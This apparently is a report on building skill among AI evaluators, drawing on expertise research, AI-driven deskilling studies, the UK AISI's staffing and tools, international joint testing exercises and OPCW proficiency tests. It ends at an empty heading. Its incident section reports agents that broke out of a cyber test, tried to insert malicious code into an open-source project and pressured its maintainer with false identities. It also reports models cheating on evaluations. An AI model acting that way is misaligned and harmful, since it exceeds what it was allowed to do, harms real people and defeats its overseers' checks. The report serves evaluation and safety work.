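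Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition is just recognition. When a fire commander senses that a floor will collapse, the commander is recognizing a resemblance to scenes stored in memory. This works only if the environment is regular enough that certain cues go with certain outcomes, and if the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Burning buildings and sick babies give reliable warning signs, whereas share prices give almost none. People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who felt patients' tongues to predict who would get typhoid, and whose predictions kept coming true because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients.

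Frontier AI evaluation meets these conditions for some tasks but falls far short of them for others. New models arrive within months of each other, so a hunch about how a model behaves can go out of date before anyone has tested it properly. The table gives a rough judgement for each task.

| Task | Regular cues? | Feedback? | Trust an experienced evaluator's intuition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a broken tool or a refusal in a transcript | Mostly, even across models | Quick: repair the tool or change the prompt, then rerun | Yes |
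| Guessing which prompt or tool will raise a score | Partly, but they shift with each model | Quick but one-sided | Somewhat |
| Estimating how much ability a test has missed | Weak | Rare, and only if someone later gets more out of the model | Not much |
| Judging that a model is safe to release | Weak, with few past cases | Late, unclear or absent | No |

When an evaluator tries to elicit an ability from a model, success proves that the model has it, but failure proves little. Feedback on safety judgments is even less informative. If she warns that a model is dangerous and nothing goes wrong after the developer adds safeguards, she can't tell whether she prevented a disaster or raised a false alarm. If she calls a model safe and nothing goes wrong, perhaps nobody tried to misuse it. After ten years of this, she might feel like an expert but have learned very little. Tests with known answers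 can supply some of the missing feedback.

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, and that neither they nor the people around them can easily tell which parts are which. Financial auditors, for example, may judge hard figures such as unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud much less well. An expert who reads transcripts well may likewise be worse at judging whether a model is safe, so a trainee should copy how the expert reads transcripts but ask for written reasons when the expert says a model is safe.

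The same article includes an encouraging example for people who want to write manuals. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before the blood test showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of the cues they used, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. One of those researchers and a colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and created a training programme for new nurses. An evaluation body could interview its best transcript readers in the same way, asking what they noticed in a particular log rather than how they read logs in general.

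### Practice with feedback

Years in a job don't guarantee much practice at its hardest parts. In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues proposed that experts owe their skill largely to deliberate practice, meaning exercises that target a particular weakness and are repeated many times with feedback. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies of deliberate practice to estimate how much of the variation in people's performance is associated with their hours of practice. This share is the square of the correlation between the two.

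| Field | Share of variation explained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 |
| Sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 |
| Professions | Under 1% | Under 0.10 |

Someone whose practice hours are one standard deviation above average would perform about half a standard deviation above average in games, but less than a tenth of a standard deviation above average in the professions. Macnamara and her colleagues also found that practice explained 24% of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities, but only 4% in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency. This fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition fairly well.

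Ericsson replied that the three had counted many activities that were not deliberate practice, because no teacher had designed them for the individual or given immediate feedback. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell recalculated the result using only studies that met this definition. Practice then explained 29% of the variation in performance, or 61% after correcting for measurement error. Macnamara's side answered that Ericsson himself had counted practice without a teacher in earlier work. The dispute is partly about what to call deliberate practice, and neither side has good data on professionals who practise in Ericsson's strict sense. The near-zero figure for professions is therefore only weak evidence that such practice fails, though it is better evidence that time spent on loosely related activities doesn't make people good at a job.

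Medicine has tried the strict kind. In 2011 William McGaghie and colleagues pooled 14 studies that compared ordinary clinical training with practice on simulators, where trainees repeated a procedure and got feedback on it. The simulator groups did far better, with an average effect of 0.71. This number is a correlation, so it isn't on the same scale as the effect sizes earlier in this report. If r is the correlation and the groups are of equal size, the conversion is

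d = 2r / √(1 − r²),

which gives about 2.0, or roughly three times the average effect of workplace training. Several of the 14 studies were by members of the same team, and the skills were mostly procedures with an agreed right way to do them, so a result this large probably wouldn't carry over to a vaguer task. But at least some of the benefit reached patients. In a 2009 study led by Jeffrey Barsuk, one of McGaghie's co-authors, doctors practised inserting a tube into a large vein until they met a set standard. Infections in their intensive care unit then fell from 3.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 days of use.

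Reading transcripts is probably similar enough to such procedures for the same approach to work. Newcomers could practise on old transcripts with confirmed faults until they reach a set score. This method doesn't work for predicting whether a model will be dangerous two years after release, because there is no stock of past cases with confirmed answers to practise on.

### When AI does the beginner's work

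Apprenticeship depends on small jobs that an expert is glad to hand over. In an evaluation team, AI can now do many of those jobs, such as searching logs, repairing tools and drafting simple tasks. Robots had already caused a similar problem in surgical training. For a study published in 2019, Matthew Beane spent two years observing surgery at five hospitals and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees take part and do more each year. A surgeon at a robot's console can control nearly all the instruments alone, and trainees in the study mostly watched.

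Only a minority of the trainees became competent. They specialised in robotics early, which cut into their general training, rehearsed on simulators and videos, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane called this "shadow learning" because it broke the profession's norms and sometimes its rules. His study can't show how common the problem is, but it shows how a hospital can formally keep its apprenticeship after the apprentices have lost most of their part in the work. This happened because the surgeons needed less help, although no one had decided to stop teaching the trainees.

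*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, an effect size of 0.74, so the average person without AI did better than about 77% of those who had it. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

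The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. This is discouraging for evaluators, who read transcripts largely to find errors.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns. People who let the assistant write everything, drifted into doing so, or kept asking it to fix their errors averaged below 40%. Those who asked only about concepts, asked for explanations along with code, or had the assistant write code and then questioned it about the result averaged 65% or more. However, each pattern had only two to seven people, and they chose it themselves, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The quiz also came straight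 after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much people remembered later. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less when using AI agents that do the work with little prompting.

Other evidence points in roughly the same direction. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 for signs of AI use. Ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams for two elite contests. Perhaps the elite programmers used AI to add to their practice while others used it instead of practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments repeatedly find that people do better work with AI but that their skill without it is flat or lower. It adds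 that nobody has yet shown AI to be eroding learning on a large scale.

Experienced people may lose skill too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The researchers told The Hospitalist that all of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But they didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

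A newer Norwegian trial didn't find the same thing. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
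|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the benefit to last, but once they allowed for differences between doctors, performance was no better after the AI period than before it. Nobody got significantly worse either. The experienced doctors did no better even with AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. It is still unclear whether experts lose skill by relying on AI, because there were so few doctors and the measures differed between the two countries. The Norwegian result is clearer about beginners, who did better work with AI for months without measurably improving their own skill.

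Evaluators will probably always have AI to help them, but they still need to be skilled enough to notice when it misreads a transcript. The assistant may also be closely related to the model under test and have the same blind spots. An evaluation team could have newcomers read each transcript and commit to a verdict before they see the AI's. It could also have all its staff read a batch without AI every month or so and track how many faults they find. Someone should supervise those sessions, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

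## How the UK AI Security Institute built its team

An apprentice needs to work beside an expert, but a government that decides to evaluate frontier AI may not employ one. In June 2023, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher. AISI opened inside that department in November 2023 and filled the gap by hiring specialists and having them test real models. It has since published its tools and an account of a serious failure, and the body that regulates its hiring has published the rules. These publications give a fairly good picture of what this approach can achieve and where it falls short.

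### From one researcher to over a hundred

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from February 2024, reports that the institute had two dozen researchers with over 165 years of combined experience, an average of about seven years. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, led by well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal. The Civil Service's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, puts the staff at about 200, over 100 of them technical.

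The early recruits had to write most of their own tests, which AISI says took thousands of hours. They also had to run them on a company's timetable, often just before a release. In October 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing that it was piloting to cope with this. Automated tests take a few days and can miss a lot. If they turn up something surprising, staff spend one or two weeks on elicitation and on reading examples closely. For the biggest jumps in ability, outside experts probe the model for several weeks, and sometimes there is also a study of people working with it. A newcomer could sensibly work through the same tiers, starting with the automated tests.

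The institute also tried to keep different kinds of specialist together. In a January 2024 recruitment notice carried by WiredGov, it advertised for research engineers to work inside every research team. The engineers would at least be able to watch experts at work, which the apprentice butchers at the wrapping machine could not do.

Growth this fast leaves new staff with few long-serving colleagues to learn from. Even if all of the first 30 had stayed, about two-thirds of the technical staff in June 2026 would have been there for just over two years at most.

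The budget won't pay for more growth of this kind. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". With inflation at 2%, the last £60 million would buy about 6% less than the first. In November 2026 the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed no open technical roles.

### Hiring outside the usual rules

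British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, which takes time. AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI approached the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, in 2024. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the Civil Service justify it.

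The two bodies piloted what the Commission calls "Class Approvals". AISI could appoint a small number of people to agreed types of job if it met set conditions, including holding technical and behavioural interviews. It had to report regularly on how it used the exemption. The Commission was satisfied enough to raise the number of appointments allowed and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

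Many of these appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a Head of Testing appointed by the institute for 24 months. If everyone in a team of 100 stayed for two years, the team would have to replace 50 people a year. AISI's turnover is probably lower, since some staff will have permanent jobs or extensions. But an evaluator who leaves after two years takes a lot of experience with her, and someone has to train her replacement.

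Applicants for technical jobs take one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. But some jobs need security vetting, and the highest level usually requires ten years' residence in the UK. A specialist who has just arrived from California could start testing models quickly but might be unable to see intelligence about which threats matter most.

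Technical staff get a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which is in effect part of their ordinary pay. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary to their pensions, so the allowance apparently earns no pension. They still earn less than they could in the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Staff also get five days a year for learning and development, about 2% of their working time, which suggests the institute expects people to arrive skilled and improve through the work.

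### Turning know-how into tools

AISI has put much of what its staff learned into software and guides that anyone can use. The best known is Inspect, a free toolkit for setting up tests, scoring them and keeping detailed logs, which AISI released in spring 2024. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. AISI reports that Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own system, because Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments use it too.

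The institute has also published guidance on skills that are harder to automate. In July 2025 it published an elicitation protocol with a checklist, and that October it described how its staff review transcripts. It later released two tools for reviewing them. Inspect Scout searches large numbers of transcripts, and Transect helps an evaluator follow an agent's steps, choose which to examine more closely and check her interpretation against the original transcript. Transect's help is similar to what Ruth gave Amina, except that Ruth gradually withdrew hers.

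In June 2026 the institute released the AISI Engineering Playbook, which covers the systems that surround a test. Most teams had been building these systems from scratch and rarely wrote down how. The Playbook divides them into five layers. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of what each layer leaves to its users.

| Layer | What it offers | What a new team still has to find |
|---|---|---|
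| Evaluate | A framework for repeatable tests that allow comparison between companies' models | Threats worth testing, and tasks that represent them |
| Isolate | Ways to contain a test according to its risk | Someone who can judge the risk |
| Connect | A controlled link to the companies' models, with records and cost limits | Agreements with the companies |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing | Engineers to maintain it all |
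| Scale | Methods for running the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download | A supercomputer, or the money to rent one |

A new team could probably save many months with this software. It could begin with a working test on its first day, and Inspect would keep proper logs even if nobody on the team yet understood why they matter. In this respect software is better than the articles and reports that proved inadequate for the laser builders Harry Collins studied, because it does part of the job even when the user doesn't understand that part. But the team would still have to judge whether an odd score is worth another week's work.

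It also can't pay for that week. Cheap tests can make a model look less capable than it is, and AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). One of AISI's newer tools reduces the cost a little by stopping a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

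The institute calls the Playbook a "snapshot" of its current methods and plans to keep updating it, and part of it needed updating within six weeks.

### When a test reached real people

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. The source was a cyber evaluation in which agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some agents had gone beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

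Seven models made 122 attempts in total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of affected runs for the company's model, Mythos 5.

| Model | Attempts | Attempts with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Spot checks could easily have missed this. Someone who read 10 of the 122 transcripts at random would have had a 41% chance of seeing none of the 10 bad ones, and by then the agents had already contacted real people.

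Specialists had chosen to leave the agents connected to the internet so that they would have the tools a real attacker would have, and had switched off some of the developers' safeguards for the same reason. AISI says this trade-off had been acceptable with earlier models and that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. One would expect this danger from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because much of the staff's considerable experience was with models that behaved differently.

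There were also more ordinary mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, which the institute's technical report lists as a possible cause, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and the first unsanctioned actions took place on Saturday 25 July, three days before general security monitoring detected the traffic.

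The institute already had most of the knowledge it needed to prevent this. It used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Its own guidelines included fitting the containment to the test, and the Playbook had devoted a whole layer to containment on 18 June. On 21 July, four days before the trouble began, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. The staff probably understood sandboxing well, but they lacked a routine that made them apply this knowledge to a familiar test. People often return from a good course without such a routine.

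AISI responded to the incident much better than it had prepared for it. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, reviewed all 122 attempts and published their findings on 4 August, a week after the discovery. They also began checking old evaluations for similar behaviour they had missed. The incident shows that hiring experts and writing good guidelines isn't enough to make a test safe. Other organisations had comparable incidents in the same period, so this one is not evidence that AISI's staff are less skilled than their peers.

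AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before restarting them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it has made all three, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Teams now have to justify internet access each time instead of getting it by default. Monitoring during each test can flag or block actions outside the test's limits. Staff design each test assuming that the model may overstep, and check that the intended solution works. With this first phase complete, the institute resumed most of its evaluation work that week. By 1 December two models had solved its hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, so demanding cyber tests were running again.

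New controls can fail too, and the institute could test them with a drill. Someone could plant a harmless but forbidden action in a routine run without warning the team, then time how long the team takes to notice.

Two later publications advise other evaluators. AISI (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the transcript contains such reasoning.

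### Practice that depends on goodwill

AISI's staff can practise on the newest models only if companies let them. Its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere is part of broader agreements between those companies and the UK government, and it has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. These arrangements don't give AISI the legal power to demand access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on the companies' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation.

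In September 2026, AISI lost access to new models for 17 days. Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold them until US agencies had finished their own reviews. For part of that time, the institute's riskiest cyber tests were still on hold, so its cyber evaluators had neither the newest models nor their most demanding exercises to work with.

A 17-day gap is too short for staff to forget how to read a transcript, but it could make AISI miss a whole round of testing. A standard evaluation takes the institute one or two weeks, so the gap could easily use up all the time available to test a new model before release. AISI could still test the model once it was public, but its findings couldn't change the decision to release it. During a longer interruption, staff's experience would gradually become outdated as new models came out.

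A new team without agreements with AI companies could still download a recent open-weight model and learn a lot about elicitation, broken tools and transcripts. AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the team would be less likely to see new kinds of behaviour early. The agents that surprised AISI in July were running on two leading companies' models with safeguards removed, which a team can test only with the companies' help.

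### Whether other governments can copy it

Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Much of the design is easy to copy because the software is free, the methods are public, and another government could write its own version of the hiring exemption in a few pages.

AISI's staff are much harder to match. If each of those ten countries wanted 100 technical staff with seven years' experience, together they would need 1,000 specialists from what Brundage and colleagues describe as a small pool. They would be competing with AI companies that pay more, with each other and with AISI. AISI began hiring in 2023, before most of these rivals existed, and a country that starts now probably can't expect to recruit as well.

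Even AISI has to keep looking for leaders. Its careers page describes Irving and Gal as former staff. In June 2026 it advertised its two top jobs at once. In one advert, the Civil Service's *Chief Research Officer*, it asked for "a significant body of research work in frontier AI", which few people have and which AI companies also want. Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, but the following September a letter from the chair of a parliamentary committee addressed Henry de Zoete as director (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Changes in leadership make it harder to keep the judgement that nobody has written down, though they needn't reduce a team's testing skill.

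Most governments will therefore have to train at least some of their evaluators. AISI's record is less helpful here than its success suggests, because it mainly shows that a government can attract people who are already skilled. A smaller country might do better to hire two or three such people, give each of them a few newcomers to teach, and start with open-weight models and Inspect. It could also concentrate on one danger, such as hacking. Visits to an established team would help its evaluators learn what the Playbook leaves out. AISI made a roughly similar arrangement in May 2026, when it signed an agreement with Australia's institute to work together on good practice in evaluation.

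The evidence that AISI's staff have improved is indirect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and other experienced testers have adopted its tools. Both count as results on Kirkpatrick's scale. But the institute also had talented recruits, early access to models and plenty of computing power, so it might have achieved much the same even if nobody had learned anything after joining. It has published no measure of how individual evaluators' work changes over time.

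AISI could track how its recruits' skills change with little extra work, since it already tests everyone who applies for a technical job. It could add a few old transcripts with known faults to that test, then give each recruit a new set of similar difficulty after six months and again after two years. The markers shouldn't know which answers came from newcomers. If the scores barely changed, AISI would know that it had chosen skilled people but taught them little.

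## Joint testing exercises and tests with a known answer

A government that can't hire a hundred specialists can still test models alongside an institute that has them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government AI institutes with ten members, including the UK, the US, Singapore, Kenya and the EU. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members have run three joint testing exercises.

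| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (hacking) |
| Other contributors | Comments from other members | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | Australia, Canada, European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two in each part, unnamed |
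| Tasks | School maths, reading, multilingual questions | Harmful requests and hacking | Agents facing leaks, fraud and hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one test | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |

The exercises are still a good public record of what evaluators discover when they check each other's work, although these models are now old and their scores are only of historical interest.

### Three teams and one maths test

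The first exercise included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These were already easy for the best models of the time, but the teams mainly wanted to see whether they could get the same result. The Singapore, UK and US teams all gave Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the US used the same examples. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their scores still differed, with Singapore getting 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%.

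The teams swapped code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's answers and to how the software extracted the final answer. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if it runs out of space before writing the answer, or writes it in a form the software can't extract. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so about six in ten of the model's apparent errors had come from the test.

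On a reading test called SQuAD 2.0, the teams chose different prompts on purpose. Singapore and the UK gave basic instructions, while the US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer refining its prompt. The test uses an F1 score, which combines precision P (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall R (how much of the right answer the model gave):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the right answer is "River Thames" and the model writes "River Thames in London", precision (the share of the model's words that are in the right answer) is 0.5, recall (the share of the right answer's words that the model included) is 1, and F1, which combines the two, is 0.67. Telling a model to answer briefly can therefore raise its score without improving its understanding. The US team got 82.7, the Singapore team 77.5 and the UK team 73.3, and none of these is the "true" score. The teams concluded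 that evaluators should record their testing choices and report how much those choices affect the result.

### Ten languages and an automated grader

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts about subjects such as privacy, crime and copyright. Some were jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. A third model graded the answers, and then speakers of each language graded them too.

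Translating a test can require knowledge of local law as well as language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Canada's team, which handled Cantonese. Its translation software kept producing Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite much of the output. The team also found a prompt meant to test whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A grader who didn't know this could have marked down a model for helping someone do something legal.

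The automated grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the grader passed the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model mentioned legal issues but explained what the sample would need. The grader passed this answer, but the human reviewer failed it.

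The human graders weren't always reliable either. Some changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers. The exercise counted the human verdict as correct whenever the two differed, so the 18.9% measures disagreement and may include human mistakes.

The UK also ran two sets of hacking tests on Mistral Large, using translations from Japan and South Korea. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this shortened the review and saved time they might have spent reconciling results.

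### Agents, tools and a wrong filename

The third exercise tested agents, which made it harder to set up. In the part on leaks and fraud, each agent got 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools, such as an email account. Members had to translate both the tasks and the tools. If they translated a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent couldn't find that person, and the translation mistake could look like a failure by the model.

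Some failures made a model look safer to an evaluator who read only the scores. One agent's rate of avoiding information leaks was eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the Canadian team explains that the agent was probably worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. The team had seen many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and it expected the agents to become less safe in that language as they became more capable.

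For the hacking part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on 119 challenges, with ten attempts at each, and then varied one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Doubling the token allowance to 5 million barely helped one model, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder set, because it was mostly repeating itself. More capable models might make better use of a bigger allowance.

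Reading the transcripts also exposed faults in the tests. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mismatch caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The search was crude, and a better agent might have worked around many of these faults, but Seah and colleagues still thought the faults might have lowered the scores.

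### What the network's members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. The network agreed that, before running a test, evaluators should decide what it is for and whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report each evaluation separately. Even a team short of time should check its results, for example by reading transcripts. Reports should include margins of error and a summary that non-specialists can understand. Evaluators should also consider other languages and cultures, and make their tests realistic enough for the results to hold outside the test.

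Members hadn't agreed on whether every evaluation needs a theory of how harm would occur, or on how much evaluators should publish about dangerous abilities.

The network completed its first best-practice document around its meeting in Seoul in July. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document gives outside evaluators specific advice on choosing benchmarks, elicitation, logging and debugging. France's institute separately advised teams with few resources to ask first which results would change a decision, then start with light tests and investigate further only where they find something. Members plan to agree on more practices, particularly for agents, but AISI's account doesn't mention a fourth joint exercise.

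### Why agreement isn't enough

Singapore's team discovered its error in 2024 because its score differed from the other two teams' scores. If all three teams had used the same faulty software, they would probably have agreed on about 90% and missed the error.

Suppose two teams each have a 30% chance of missing a particular fault. If they work independently, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they share software that hides the fault, both can miss it 30% of the time, and the second team's result adds no information to the first's. The common settings that saved so much time in 2025 have this drawback. Teams could get most of the benefit of both approaches by running a small test separately and explaining any differences before agreeing on settings for the full test.

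Agreement doesn't even guarantee an accurate write-up. In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues' analysis found that Model E did worse at higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random, while Model F was unaffected. Their summary of key findings swaps the two models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the error, although nine governments and institutions had taken part.

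As far as is known, none of the exercises measured whether participants became better evaluators, and many participants got little practice at running tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that only three members ran the hacking evaluations in the third exercise. Others read transcripts, which is valuable practice, or translated and graded. Some of the experience may also have gone to people outside government. For the second exercise, Australia drew on researchers from five organisations, including a university institute and a security company, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

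There is some evidence that the network as a whole learned. After the second exercise, members asked that human graders not see the automated grader's verdicts, and in the third Singapore put those verdicts on a separate sheet. The third exercise also used two automated graders instead of one. But although running each test several times was a recommendation from the second exercise, members again reported a single run for each model and language in the leaks and fraud part of the third. AISI also didn't manage to apply its own written guidelines on containment everywhere.

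### How chemical weapons laboratories prove their skill

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty banning these weapons. It needs laboratories whose results are correct, not merely consistent with each other, because a wrong result could lead to a false accusation against a country. It therefore sends real samples only to "designated" laboratories, which have to keep passing proficiency tests.

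*OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. An experienced laboratory prepares samples of materials such as soil and water and adds between four and nine chemicals connected to chemical weapons. The samples can be heavily contaminated with other substances. In a test in 2000, participants had to remove fuel oil from the soil before they could detect much else. Participants also receive blanks, which are samples of similar material without the added chemicals.

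The laboratories have 15 days to identify the chemicals, and need consistent evidence from at least two techniques for each one. A different laboratory then marks their reports. In the scoring that Konopski and colleagues describe, a laboratory gains a point for each chemical it identifies correctly, loses a point for each one it misses, and fails the whole test if it reports a chemical that isn't there. Three laboratories failed the fiftieth test for this reason, according to OPCW (2022).

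OPCW (2026) gives the results of the 58th test, which had seven chemicals. The table covers the 25 regular participants and leaves out the two laboratories that helped run the test and five that took part on trial.

| Grade | Requirement | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven chemicals, with enough data | 12 |
| B | Six of the seven | 8 |
| C | More identified than missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

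A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data weren't good enough for any of them. This was an extreme case of a common problem. The 25 laboratories could have earned credit for 175 identifications and failed to earn it for 28. The laboratory didn't report the chemical in only 5 of those cases, and in the other 23 it gave the right name without enough evidence. Nine laboratories had this trouble with the same chemical, which would be an obvious subject for their next training session.

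AI evaluators could use the same rule. A team that says a model is hiding something would get credit only if it identified what the model was hiding and provided transcripts that would convince a sceptical reader.

To gain designation, a laboratory needs outside accreditation of its quality system and must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests. It also needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. Once designated, it normally has to take a test every calendar year. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend or withdraw its designation, and then stops sending it real samples. In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories, four of them suspended, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026).

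A laboratory that makes a mistake must explain the cause and what it has done about it before taking another test. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* also describes a programme that pairs laboratories and exchanges their staff for hands-on training. So a laboratory can find a weakness in one test, get help with it, and see in the next whether the help worked. A Romanian laboratory got a D in 2024, then a C and a B. These grades don't show what caused the improvement, and the tests may have differed in difficulty. But no AI evaluation body has published even this much about its own performance.

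The tests have weaknesses. A laboratory knows when it is taking one and can assign its best people. The samples may also be easier to handle than real ones. LLNL's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, by a designated American laboratory, notes that the tests of its time labelled which container held the sample and which held the blank. Real samples would arrive in three unmarked containers. The laboratory wrote a practice report to see how a test with unmarked containers might work.

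### Models with a planted flaw

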